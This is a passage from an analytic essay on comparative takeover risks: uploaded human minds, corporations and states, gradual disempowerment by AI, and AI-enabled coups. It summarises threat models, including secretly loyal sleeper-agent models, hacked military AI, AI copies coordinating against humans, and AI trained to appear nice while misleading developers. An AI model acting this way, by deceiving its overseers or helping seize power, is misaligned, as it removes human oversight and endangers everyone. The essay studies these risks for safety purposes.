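The more immediate difficulty is that genetically enhanced children would probably grow up too late to affect the outcome in either direction unless advanced AI is delayed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk to whose judgement Benson-Tilsen partly defers, recommends amplification on the assumption that people have first delayed advanced AI.

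### What an upload is and how far off it is

An uploaded human would not have to grow up. *Can software suffer?* (2014) quotes Anders Sandberg, who describes whole brain emulation as copying the functional structure of a nervous system into software. The best current scanning methods would destroy the brain, because they work on thin slices of dead tissue.

A scan shows which neurons connect to which, but to emulate a brain, engineers also need to know how neurons respond to signals and change with experience. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* treats the slow changes that underlie learning as the critical uncertainty. A model without them might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form new memories.

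Researchers have made the most progress emulating very small brains. In 2024, a group at Berkeley used the complete wiring diagram of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, to reproduce how the fly responds to sugar, feeds and grooms itself. According to Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer*, the group silenced most of the virtual brain to do this, and the model could not fly, socialize or learn. The most advanced model of a whole worm can crawl but not learn. No wiring diagram of a mouse brain exists yet.

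In 2024, a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. The simulation used 14,000 graphics chips and covered about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed, so it must have run for about ten hours. But the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan about a million times too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of the connections it should have, so the simulation matched the size of a human brain more closely than it reproduced any person's mind.

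Uploads will probably arrive in a world that already has advanced AI. Schons roughly guesses that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s, give or take 20 to 50 years, and cost tens of billions of dollars. Saad (2025) contrasts the modest progress on detailed brain emulation with the rapid progress of AI. A highly capable AI might speed up the research, but the 2026 memo estimates that it would still take at least six months, and more likely over a year, because growing cells and preparing tissue take time.

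### Copying, speed, editing and selection

Once a mind is software, its owner can copy it along with its skills and memories, as with an AI. The owner can also run it faster than a living brain, pause it, or restore an earlier version. *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson's book about a society of uploads, considers some that run a thousand times as fast as a human.

The first uploads would be much less impressive. By the memo's estimates, each would need 10,000 to 40,000 advanced AI chips, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and think at most about five times as fast as a person. All the AI chips projected to exist by the end of 2027 could run only about 5,000 uploads. The writer made these rough calculations with extensive help from an AI model, but they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the first uploads to outnumber humans. Costs could fall, however. If they halved every two years,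 they would fall to a hundredth of their initial level in about 13 years.

Editing an upload would be harder than copying one. Hanson assumes that only a limited set of tweaks will be possible, because people will still understand brains poorly. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes a way to improve uploads without much understanding of how they work. A company could try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies of one upload, or alter their software to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would probably impair the copies or make them mentally ill. The company would use the few copies that improved as the template for the next round and delete the rest.

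Selecting among copies of an upload is like embryo selection, but without the wait for children to grow up. If one round took a month, a company could complete 300 rounds in the 25 years between one human generation and the next. The company would be selecting for productivity, and other traits could change without anyone intending it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that kindness has a correlation of -0.1 with productivity among the copies. Each time the company kept the most productive of a million copies, kindness would fall by about half a standard deviation on average. Ten rounds would lower it by almost five standard deviations, provided that each round produced as much new variation as the last.

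### Superorganisms

Shulman expects competition to favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of related uploads whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Such a group could save an upload in its most productive state, such as after a good night's sleep, then make a fresh copy for every short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for jobs that take less than an hour. An upload that feared deletion would refuse or try to escape.

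Some people might accept such an existence. In a survey of philosophers that Shulman cites, more than a third leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Someone with this view might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for a country, particularly if other copies would continue their projects.

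In an unregulated market, owners would keep copying uploads until wages barely covered the cost of the hardware. A group with even a modest advantage could then outbid the others for computers, and uploads who cared mainly about their own survival would be unable to afford them. Countries that banned superorganisms might fall behind those that allowed them. Shulman also imagines a war in which striking first would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would find this terrible, but a superorganism could treat it as a larger version of its daily deletions and then replace the dead with new copies.

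Superorganisms would also be unusually good at staying united. A government could test one upload thoroughly, copy it millions of times to staff an army and a police force, and regularly replace the copies with fresh ones before their opinions drifted. There might be as many of these officials as there are other residents. This could protect a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent. Two rival states could also send joint teams of their own uploads to inspect each other's territory, and reset the inspectors after each visit so they took no secrets home.

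Shulman therefore thinks that one group with bad values could more easily take control of everything, but also that good uploads could more easily stop a race in which everyone makes risky changes to their own minds to keep up. He recommends choosing and testing the earliest uploads very carefully, because later ones may all descend from them.

The argument assumes that copies will remain loyal to each other, and this assumption has the least evidence behind it. A person may sincerely agree in advance to be deleted, then feel differently when the time comes. Shulman answers that companies could select for copies that do not change their minds. That would make the superorganism more stable, but it would also make its members less like the person who first agreed to be scanned.

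### Whether the change would be gradual

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, argue that the danger of uploading depends largely on which parts of the technology come first. They think it would be safer to have uploads sooner, because slower computers would make their impact more gradual. If scanning and software were ready long before computers were fast enough, uploads would at first be few and slow, whereas if fast computers came first, the first success could lead to a huge population of uploads almost at once. They also think, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more uploads would then exist at the start.

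Eckersley and Sandberg attach great importance to computer security. If the owners of computers can keep control of them, an upload has to earn or buy the processing time it needs to grow. If processing time is easy to steal, an upload, or a government that owns one, can make many copies of the upload at other people's expense. Eckersley and Sandberg favour open research if computers can be made secure, but think openness may be more dangerous if they cannot. They tentatively expected that computers could be made secure.

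Events since 2014 make that less reassuring. The Hugging Face attack showed that AI agents can already break into a company's computers. Defenders can use AI too, so it is unclear which side will have the advantage. But uploads will probably arrive when attackers have much better tools than Eckersley and Sandberg had seen. Their other safeguard, the computing power an upload needs, looks stronger. Computers have become far faster since 2014, but one upload would still need thousands of the best chips, and anyone who stole that many would probably be noticed.

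### Whether one person's values would survive

Shah's confidence in uploads assumes that an upload wants what the original person wanted. The first threat to this assumption is an inaccurate copy. Antidepressants alter how people process emotion, and a small genetic difference can measurably affect how someone thinks. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests that an upload with slightly wrong rules for learning might resemble someone who has been on a drug for years, still recognizable but with a different personality. In the worst case, it might be "effectively drunk or insane".

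Engineers may be tempted to hide errors in an upload. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, expect that recording individual cells throughout a human brain will probably remain infeasible. Engineers could train a neural network to fill in for the missing measurements. The upload might then pass for the original person in a short conversation but drift over months, because its artificial parts would learn in ways that no human brain does. The more gaps engineers filled this way, the more the doubts about an AI's values would also apply to the upload's.

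Deliberate editing could cause an upload's values to drift even if the first copy were perfect. Suppose the values after each edit have a correlation of 0.99 with the values before it, and the errors are independent. After 48 edits, the correlation with the original values would be below 0.62, the break-even point in the earlier example of a million outcomes. After 100 it would be 0.37. An upload, unlike a living person, could guard against this by keeping an unedited copy of itself running and giving it a veto over every change. But the unedited copy might be unable to follow its much cleverer successor's plans, and the successor might find ways to persuade it.

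A 2022 LessWrong thread asked readers to imagine themselves uploaded. Most of the discussion was about how power would affect a person whose values had survived the process. One reader expected to edit their mind very cautiously, because valuing humanity was part of who they were. Another thought a few people could be trusted, but some would be obviously bad choices and others, possibly most, would betray humanity once they could get away with it. In this reader's view, uploading one of the trustworthy few would mean that the problem of giving a superintelligence good values was already solved, but the solution wouldn't help anyone build an AI because it would lie somewhere in that person's upbringing and billions of years of evolution.

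Other readers were less hopeful. The saying that power corrupts implies that people often behave well while they are weak, perhaps even believing they are good, and then abuse power once they have it. One reader remarked that only fear of punishment or disapproval restrains some people, and that one or two percent of the population are psychopaths. Another suggested imagining life as a random stranger in a world where your present self had almost unlimited power, and said they certainly would not want to live in such a world.

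Choosing the wrong person to upload is more dangerous if the upload can be copied. If 1% of people are psychopaths, a million people chosen at random will include about 10,000, and the other 990,000 can restrain them. If one person is chosen at random and copied a million times, there is a 1% chance that every copy is a psychopath, with no others among them to provide restraint. Careful screening would improve these odds, but no test can show how someone would behave with more power than any human has ever held. The people choosing might also want that power for themselves.

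Christiano, whom the thread had named as a possible candidate, thought the question had little to do with aligning AI. What a person would do with such power depends on what they would want in their new position and how sanely they could behave. He liked to think that the world should be unusually happy to empower him, and he expected to quickly hand the power on to others. But he did not consider himself aligned with humanity, and he doubted that humanity is the kind of thing anyone can be aligned with. He was not aligned with anyone, except perhaps himself, in the way that people want AI to be aligned with them.

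The standard for AI is stricter because it concerns whose wishes the system tries to carry out. A decent person has their own projects and opinions, and will sometimes overrule others for what seem like good reasons. Such a person could fail to meet this standard and still produce a good future, but everyone else would depend on that person's decency and have no way to correct a mistake.

Shah's view that these changes are broadly fine is reasonable for enhanced children, who would inherit human values and whose abilities would rise over decades while other people watched. But Shah underestimates the risk from uploads. They would also inherit human values, but once hardware became cheap, their numbers and abilities could grow within months, and people might not notice in time that copying or editing had changed what the uploads wanted. A takeover by uploads would probably destroy less of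 what people value than a takeover by misaligned AI, because even a damaged human mind may keep some affection for other people, but it could be just as likely to succeed if hardware were cheap enough.

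## Corporations and states

Unlike aliens and uploads, corporations and states already exist. They can do things that no individual can, and they pursue aims that few of their members would have chosen for themselves. If powerful agents with imperfect values tend to ruin the world, corporations and states have had plenty of time to do it. They haven't, which is one reason to doubt the case for AI risk.

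### The case for AI risk, restated for corporations

Grace objects that the standard case for AI risk "proves too much about corporations". She sets out the case in three steps, then replaces AI with corporations.

| Step | For AI | For corporations |
|---|---|---|
| They will pursue goals | Goal-directed systems are economically useful, training may produce them by accident, and inconsistent ones have reasons to become more consistent | Goal-directed corporations are economically useful, and inconsistent ones have the same reasons to become more consistent |
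| Their goals will be about as bad for people as an empty universe | Useful goals that are also safe are hard to find, goals that are useful at first and disastrous later are easy to find, and nobody knows how to give an AI a specific goal | The same holds for a corporation, which might maximize revenue usefully for years until it is strong enough to harm society openly |
| They will take control of the future | AI could destroy humanity quickly, or gather power gradually because it is far more intelligent than people | A corporation could do either of these for the same reasons |

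The point about training has no real equivalent for corporations, but Grace doesn't think the argument depends on it. If the rest carries over, we should expect corporations to end human control of the future. Grace thinks the argument identifies real problems with corporations, but hardly anyone considers those problems a threat to humanity's existence. The argument ought to rule out a world roughly like ours. Large organizations seek power and have goals that differ from most people's, yet their goals overlap with ours enough that many people are glad they exist, and other organizations mostly keep them under control.

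Corporations consist of humans, who can restrain them, and they may not be smart or coherent enough to take over. Grace doesn't deny that corporations differ from AI in these ways, but she argues that any difference used to explain why corporations are safe must become a premise of the argument about AI. For example, if corporations are safe because their members coordinate badly, then the case for AI risk needs evidence that AI systems will coordinate well.

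The challenge is fair, and it gives a way to test each proposed difference between corporations and AI. The difference must be a feature of corporations that explains why they have done limited harm and that AI is likely to lack.

### Work that many people can share

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, argues that corporations outdo individuals only on work that many people can divide among themselves. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But a company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010 could have done little better than pick its strongest player, and it would have lost to the world champion. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of people who voted on each move over the internet.

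Hiring more people raises the skill of a company's best employee, but slowly. If skill follows a bell curve, growing from 1,000 people to a million raises the best employee's skill by only about 1.6 standard deviations.

Most work lies somewhere between chess and aircraft design. If a share s of a job has to be done in sequence and N people can divide the rest without any loss, then

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 - s) / N)

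If 10% of a task must be done sequentially and the rest can be split evenly, ten people finish about 5.3 times as fast as one person and a thousand people 9.9 times as fast, but no number of people can reach 10 times. A corporation can't make its employees think faster. A thousand copies of an AI that thinks five times as fast as a person would also do the sequential part five times as fast, so they would finish the task about 50 times as fast as one person.

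Arbital considers corporate strategy more like Go than like aircraft design. Corporations often seem less shrewd than their chief executives, and an outsider can often see a better plan than the company's. Corporations also show little interest in improving how they think. Very few run internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time, perhaps because the results would embarrass overconfident managers. Companies also can't redesign their employees' brains, though they can reorganize their staff.

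This explains a good deal about corporations, but its relevance to AI depends on how capable the AI is. Arbital compares corporations with an imagined superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. Such a superintelligence could improve its own algorithms, solve problems that need one very large mind, and think of tactics that no human has imagined. A million copies of a human-level AI would have none of these advantages. They would be faster than a corporation and probably better coordinated, but on a problem they couldn't divide, they would do no better than a single copy. Arbital's reply therefore answers Grace's challenge only if we also assume that AI will surpass the best humans at thinking that can't easily be divided.

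### Size, coordination and shared interests

Even the largest corporations each employ only a small part of humanity. Walmart, one of the largest employers in the world, has about 2.1 million workers, or roughly one person in 4,000. No company has an obvious way to become stronger than everyone else combined, whereas developers can keep making AI systems more capable and can copy them.

A group's small size limits its power less than it seems to, as the conquistadors showed, and one corporation has conquered a large territory. The East India Company, a British trading company with shareholders, gained the right to collect taxes in Bengal in 1765. Over the following decades, its private army, most of whose soldiers were Indian, brought much of India under its rule. The British government took over its territories only in 1858. This history suggests that people today are safe from such conquests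 largely because governments wouldn't allow them, rather than because corporations are too small or too stupid to attempt them. It doesn't show that Walmart could do the same, since the East India Company had support from a powerful state and faced divided opponents.

Poor coordination is a better explanation. The people in a corporation share only some of its aims and communicate slowly and imperfectly. Suppose a plan to seize power needs 1,000 employees, each with an independent 99% chance of going along with it. The chance that nobody refuses or warns the authorities is about 0.004%. A thousand copies of one AI, each with the same 99% chance, might all decide the same way, which would give the plan a 99% chance of going ahead. Copies may diverge after working on different tasks, but that doesn't mean they would leak secrets as often as people do.

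Personal incentives make coordination even harder. An executive may turn down a profitable crime for fear of prison. Arbital points out that even if a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the people who took the legal risk would receive only part of the benefit.

Institutions also tend to be weak when they act against their members' shared interests. Arbital gives the example of a board of directors that decides to turn everyone into paperclips, including themselves, but notes that the humans in the company might balk. An AI's copies might not object, so this difference also passes Grace's test.

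A corporation's need for human members is a good defence against attempts to kill everyone, but a poor one against harm to outsiders whose interests the members don't share. Tobacco companies found plenty of employees willing to sell a product that killed customers. Employees can also take part in something that will eventually hurt them, if each contributes only a little and is paid now.

### Rivals of similar strength

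A corporation also has to deal with competitors of its own size, larger alliances, governments, the public and the firms it trades with, all made up of humans who think as fast as its own staff. Arbital adds that governments can punish the managers personally, however much the company stands to gain.

The stronger everyone else is, the more capability an agent needs to take over. A modern platoon could probably have beaten the Inca army more easily than Pizarro's men did, but it could not conquer modern Peru, which has modern weapons too. Similarly, if several developers have AI systems of similar ability, and people can use some of them to watch the others, an AI strong enough to overpower the world of 2026 might be too weak to overpower the world that exists when it is built.

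This difference therefore makes corporations less worrying without necessarily showing that AI is dangerous. Rivalry between AI systems would fail to protect humans if the systems cooperated against them, which could be easier for copies of the same model, or if one system got far ahead of the others. Arbital describes a scenario in which a leading project is two months ahead of the next when its AI starts improving itself. If that AI thought 50 times as fast as a person (a number chosen only for illustration), it could do about eight years' worth of human thinking before its rival reached the same point.

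Grace's comparison weakens any argument that moves directly from imperfect goals to catastrophe. The argument about AI also needs premises about individual ability, coordination and the strength of rivals, and the evidence for these is uneven. AI systems can already be copied and run at high speed, but none has shown better strategic judgement than the best humans across most of the work that a takeover would require. The possibility of a decisive lead over all rivals remains speculative.

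### The record of states

Governments may be a better comparison for AI than corporations, because people worry most about the most powerful AI systems, and governments are the most powerful human organizations. Corporations have a fairly mild record partly because governments restrain them. No government would let a company keep a nuclear arsenal, for example, though nobody could stop the strongest governments from building their own.

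The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that nine states held about 12,200 nuclear warheads in January 2025, about 2,100 of them on high alert. Governments have come close to launching such weapons by mistake. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, by some accounts, the captain of a Soviet submarine wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships, but another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree.

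The absence of a nuclear war so far is weak evidence that the danger is small. The world has had at least two nuclear powers for 77 years. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would still have been 46%. At 5% a year, that chance would have been only 2%. The record makes a very high annual risk unlikely, but it can't distinguish a risk of 1% from a negligible one.

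States have also deliberately killed enormous numbers of people. The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting deaths in battle. That is about 7% of the world's population in 1950. Other scholars dispute his total, but the lower estimates are also horrifying. Nazi Germany alone murdered about six million Jews. Most of its officials and soldiers were not among the people it meant to kill, so the interests they shared with the victims did little to stop the killing.

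Given these figures, Grace's comparison offers little reassurance if superhuman organizations are our best guide to superhuman AI. "Problems within the power of humans to keep under control" plausibly describes corporations, but it is a poor description of governments that could kill hundreds of millions of people in an afternoon. States acquired this ability in the mid-twentieth century and came close to using it by accident within two decades.

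On takeover, though, the historical record supports Grace's argument. No state has ruled everyone or lasted forever. Several powerful governments with terrible goals have collapsed, changed or been defeated. No government has even eliminated dissent in its own country. States have rarely attempted world conquest and have had little chance of achieving it, so the expected loss from a state takeover has been low. This excludes the expected loss from nuclear war, which could destroy civilization without giving anyone control.

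No state has conquered the world, but how reassuring that is depends on why states failed. For most of history they had no means of ruling the whole planet, so their failure over those thousands of years mainly shows that weak agents fail. Since then, states have been limited by rivals with similar weapons and by their need for the cooperation of millions of people. A state with much better AI than its rivals might escape both limits.

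### How institutions come to serve people

People can often get what they want from companies and states whose leaders don't care about them, because these institutions need them. A company needs workers to make its products and customers to buy them. A state needs taxpayers, officials, soldiers and enough public acceptance to govern. These groups can refuse to cooperate, so institutions have a reason to treat them reasonably well.

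Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI could end companies' and states' dependence on people without ever trying to seize power. Companies would replace workers with AI because it was cheaper, then let it make more of their decisions because it was faster. Governments would get most of their revenue from taxes on AI companies and depend on AI to write laws and run offices. AI would also produce more of the music, news and companionship that shape what people believe. At present, ideas that make their followers unable to work or survive tend to die out with them. Once the economy no longer needed people, such ideas could spread without weakening the companies or states that promoted them.

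The changes would reinforce one another. A government that didn't need workers would have less reason to protect their wages. Poorer citizens would have less influence on politics, and AI-made persuasion might make it harder for them to organize. Kulveit and colleagues expect this loss of influence to become global and permanent, and think it could end in extinction, because people would have to compete for the land, energy and food they need. They don't think making each AI do what its designers want would be enough to prevent this, and say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it.

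People's bargaining power depends on what an institution would lose without them, and their share of the economy is only a rough guide to this. Suppose a government collects 100 a year, including 80 from people's work, and meeting protesters' demands would cost it 30. A general strike would cost it 80, so it gives in. If AI replaces most workers and people's work brings in only 5, the government can ignore the same strike. But if AI brings in an extra 900 while people's work still brings in 80, giving in is still cheaper than the strike, even though people now supply only about 8% of the government's revenue.

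States funded by oil are the nearest existing case to a government funded by taxes on AI. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI by the token (the small piece of text that a language model processes), compares such a future government with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which earn most of their income from oil. The paper claims that most people in these countries live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which spend some of their oil income on free education, health care and public-sector jobs. But citizens there have little say in who rules them, so the comparison better supports the prediction that people would lose their political influence than the prediction that they would starve. Bales also drew this distinction, between disenfranchisement and incapacitation. Norway became rich from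 oil and remained a democracy, probably because it already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil.

Oil states still need people for many jobs, including in the army and the police. A state that used AI for everything would need people less than any oil state does, so the danger may be greater than it is in those countries.

### What the models assume

*Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) measures people's economic power P as their share of all income from labour:

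P = wL / (wL + vA)

Here L is the amount of work people do and w is their wage, while A is the amount of work AI does and v is its wage. If people and AI each do 100 units of work at a wage of 1, people have half the economic power. If AI's work grows to 900 units at the same wage and the human wage falls to 0.25, people have less than 3%. The paper assumes that human wages fall exponentially as AI does more work, so in its model human economic power collapses completely.

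The result follows from the assumption about wages. The measure also leaves out income from shares, land and other property, which would matter more as wages fell. A shrinking share doesn't have to mean poverty, since 3% of an economy 100 times as large would be six times as much as half of the original economy.

Whether wages would collapse depends on whether people will always be able to find valuable work that AI can't yet do, which is an open question. Nottingham's *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* traces the only chart in *Gradual Disempowerment* to a scenario that Korinek and Suh published in 2024. In that scenario, there is a limit to how complex productive tasks can be, so AI eventually does all of them and the human share of income falls to nothing. Korinek and Suh also describe a scenario in which tasks can be endlessly complex and people keep their share, at least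 at first.

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) focus on who makes decisions. They warn that no single change in a gradual loss of power has to look catastrophic. They advise governments and companies to track how many humans belong to their decisive coalitions, the groups whose agreement is enough to settle a question.

A committee of nine that decides by majority vote could replace one human member with an AI every year. With four AIs, every majority would still have to include a human. After the fifth replacement, the AIs could outvote the humans on everything, although that replacement would seem no more significant than the fourth. Moon and Boudreaux want organizations to check whether they could return decisions to humans if necessary. This would require people who still understood the work, and an organization that had relied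 on AI for ten years might have none left.

People could lose influence while formally remaining in charge. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which studies how people use language models in practice, predicts that human workers will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with AI working alone. If the people in these teams let the AI shape their judgements, the teams' work could drift away from what people value. The teams might still outcompete other workers because they were more efficient.

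### Whether everyone would lose power

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay that describes itself as very rough, accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. If wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who would still be human and could have an AI invest their money. Even if AI systems earned wages, they are easy to copy, so competition could push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. People with money would also still decide which films, news and companions to pay for, even if AI made all of them.

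The essay also asks how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose control. If their AI systems were aligned, they could ask for honest advice and would hear that they were about to lose power. They would also be few enough to make a deal. The essay's guess is that everyone losing power, even though the technical problem of alignment has been solved, is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

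*gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* defends *Gradual Disempowerment* against the point about separate safeguards, arguing that critics pass the problem from one system to the next. Asked about the economy, they say the state can regulate it. Asked about the state, they say culture can influence it, and asked about culture, they say people with economic power can shape it. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but all three systems would come to need people less at the same time.

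This is a good criticism of anyone who relies on one system to rescue another. It doesn't answer the point about ownership, because shareholders have legal rights whether or not a company needs them. But those rights depend on a state that enforces them, and owning the old sources of wealth may not bring a share of the new ones. Before the Industrial Revolution, England's landowners had most of the country's wealth and political connections, yet other people built the factories and gained much of the new wealth. Many monarchs who once had nearly absolute power have become figureheads. In both cases the new holders of power were human, and the old ones mostly still lived comfortably.

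The remaining disagreement is about how strong competition would be. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. One lets its AI systems pursue growth however they like, and the other insists that humans stay in charge and so grows more slowly. If the first grows by 10% a year and the second by 9%, the cautious group will still have about 39% of their combined wealth after 50 years. If AI allows growth of 100% a year and caution reduces that to 80%, the cautious group's share will be about 0.5%. It would still be far richer than when it started, so it would lose control of its own future only if the other group could take what it had. Competition disempowers everyone if the losers can't keep what they own, or if it forces every group to give up caution. Laws, treaties and secure borders would allow cautious groups to survive.

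*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds a different version of the scenario more convincing. It imagines about 20 leading AI companies whose systems don't try to seize power but aren't fully honest or devoted to their users. People prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, and they gradually come to think it's fine for AI to use resources for its own pointless projects. The few who object use AI less and start fewer companies, so their influence shrinks. The essay doubts that such mild misalignment would last, since millions of AI systems could work on improving alignment for years. They would probably succeed unless they were sabotaging the work, in which case the danger would be ordinary misaligned AI.

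### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks that these scenarios leave out most of what people do when they feel threatened. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each loss of influence leads to another, and nothing counteracts this. Jedlička expects movements for and against AI, political conflict, and different choices in different countries, any of which could slow, reverse or redirect the process.

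These reactions would depend on what people believed about AI as much as on what it could do. If enough customers expect a bank to fail and withdraw their money, even a sound bank may fail. Jedlička suggests that the expectation of extremely powerful AI could likewise cause a sudden break in society before any such AI existed, and calls this a "social singularity".

Resistance certainly makes a smooth loss of power less likely. But Jedlička's objection is weaker late in the process than early on. Strikes, boycotts and refusals to obey orders work because someone needs the labour, money or obedience that people withhold. If the disempowerment scenario is right, people will feel most threatened at about the time these methods stop working. Conflict could also make things worse, since a government afraid of its citizens might hurry to replace them with AI.

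*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving much of the work on disempowerment until later, because a gradual problem will become easier to understand as it develops and capable AI will be able to help. *Position* recommends that governments pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to do so. Waiting is sensible when the main obstacle is ignorance, but it's a mistake for laws that ordinary people can secure only while governments still need their work, such as a guaranteed share of the income from AI.

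### When institutions run on AI

The differences raised in reply to Grace apply to institutions made up of humans, which think at human speed, coordinate poorly, and lose power when their members refuse to cooperate. A corporation or state that replaced its members with AI would lose these limits one by one. In the earlier invented example, the weak agent's expected loss became about 100 times higher after it gained capability, and such an institution would move in the same direction.

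Human control of AI also depends on institutions. OpenAI was willing to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, but competition could make companies less willing to shelve a model, and governments that depended on AI companies for revenue might be less willing to force them to. AI can therefore weaken the institutions that limit the danger from misaligned AI.

It is misleading to estimate the risks from misaligned AI and from corporations or states separately and add them up. Suppose someone gives each a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 9.75%. If both estimates describe the same events, in which a company hands its decisions to an AI that it can't control, the chance is only 5%. Both estimates could also be too low if the person reached each one by assuming that the other risk was under control.

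Research that makes AI obey its owners reduces the danger from misaligned AI. But it may also increase the danger from institutions, because soldiers and officials sometimes refuse orders that a perfectly obedient AI would carry out.

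## A person or small group that seizes power with AI

Every dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers. If AI could replace them and always obeyed its owner, one person might be able to seize a country and keep it. The human values behind such a takeover would not necessarily make it better than one by misaligned AI, because they would be the values of someone willing to seize power, and such people may be among the worst people.

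### How AI could make a coup easier

A coup is a seizure of government by a small group, usually by force or the threat of it. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, according to *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, because the plotters kept the rest of the army from intervening. Mature democracies rarely have coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. A plotter there would have to recruit many people.

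The report covers AI that is better than the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and cyberattack, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. No AI system can do all of this yet. If one could, and its designers made it obey a single person, that person would no longer need to recruit other people to seize power.

A leader could demand such obedience openly. The head of state is often also the formal head of the armed forces, so it would seem natural for military robots to follow his orders. Their designers would have to decide what the robots should do if he and the courts disagreed about the law, and in a crisis the designers might have little time to decide. Today's military AI leaves legal judgements to its human operators. Robots that refused illegal orders would have to make those judgements themselves, and commanders may not want to trust them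 to do so.

An AI could also be secretly loyal to someone. If the head of an AI company had replaced his researchers with obedient AI, he could tell it to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model could pass the loyalty on to its successor, and so on until models loyal to him were running an army's drones. Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it. Forethought says their deception is basic and easy to discover, and that it would currently be very difficult to build a loyalty into a prominent AI system unnoticed. It would become easier if AI did all the work, because there would be no human colleagues to notice.

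Finally, a few people might have much better AI than everyone else. Companies use their models internally for months before releasing them, and a head start of a few months could become an enormous lead once AI speeds up its own development. Executives could also demand versions without the usual safeguards, perhaps arguing that these slow them down.

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI:

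| Route | Who might use it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | A head of state or senior officer | Military AI that puts one person's orders above the law |
| Secret loyalty | Most likely an AI company executive | Military AI with a hidden loyalty that no test has found |
| Hacking | Anyone with far better cyber capabilities than the defenders | Widespread military AI, probably with many shared flaws |
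| Secret build-up | An executive or official with exclusive access to advanced AI | AI that can design and manufacture weapons with almost no human help |

Only the last route would work against an army that used no AI. In the report's example, a company's AI automates most work and builds a huge number of factories and robots. When the government tries to break up the company, the chief executive orders the robots to build an army of tiny drones.

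AI could also help with older ways of seizing power. An elected leader could use it to win large majorities, find legal loopholes and prosecute opponents selectively, while AI replaced the officials who might have objected. Coups often succeed by making success look inevitable. If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, plotters could hack it and use it to tell all of them at once that the coup had already succeeded.

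The report describes scenarios without estimating their probabilities, and most of them require one group to have much better AI than its rivals. If several companies and countries have similar systems, they can watch for secret loyalties and defend against hacking. The flawed chain of command seems the most plausible route because it doesn't require such a lead. A head of state could use authority he already has, and the robots would only have to be good enough to replace soldiers.

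Seizing power with AI is also one of the easier routes to block. Forethought recommends that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup, and that armies buy their AI from several companies. It also calls for outside experts to search models for secret loyalties, and for security strong enough to stop a company's own executives from tampering with the models. A determined leader might remove these protections, but they could still stop the many people who would seize power only if it were easy.

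Several of these measures would also help against misaligned AI, since a search for hidden loyalties might find other hidden goals. But the two dangers sometimes require different policies. A single government project with no competitors could spend more time on alignment, but it would also give very few people control of the most powerful AI.

### Whether AI is nicer than people

Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025) compares the likely results of a takeover by a person using AI with those of a takeover by AI itself. Davidson says that people fall far short of their own moral standards, while current AI systems are humble, cooperative and kind. He expects future systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

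Davidson's explanation is that people and AI learn from different rewards. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and people still often gain from selfishness during their own lives. AI learns from text that contains plenty of selfishness and cruelty, but developers then reward it for appearing nice and helpful. They can monitor it constantly and, to some extent, read its thoughts, which no parent or teacher can do with a child. Davidson adds that even if developers sometimes reward bad behaviour by mistake, they reward good behaviour far more than evolution or a human upbringing did.

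The weak point is again that training rewards AI for *appearing* nice, so a very capable system could learn to trick developers into overrating its work. Davidson hopes developers can use AI they already trust to check more capable systems. In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader thought it quite unlikely that anyone could detect selfishness in a superhuman AI.

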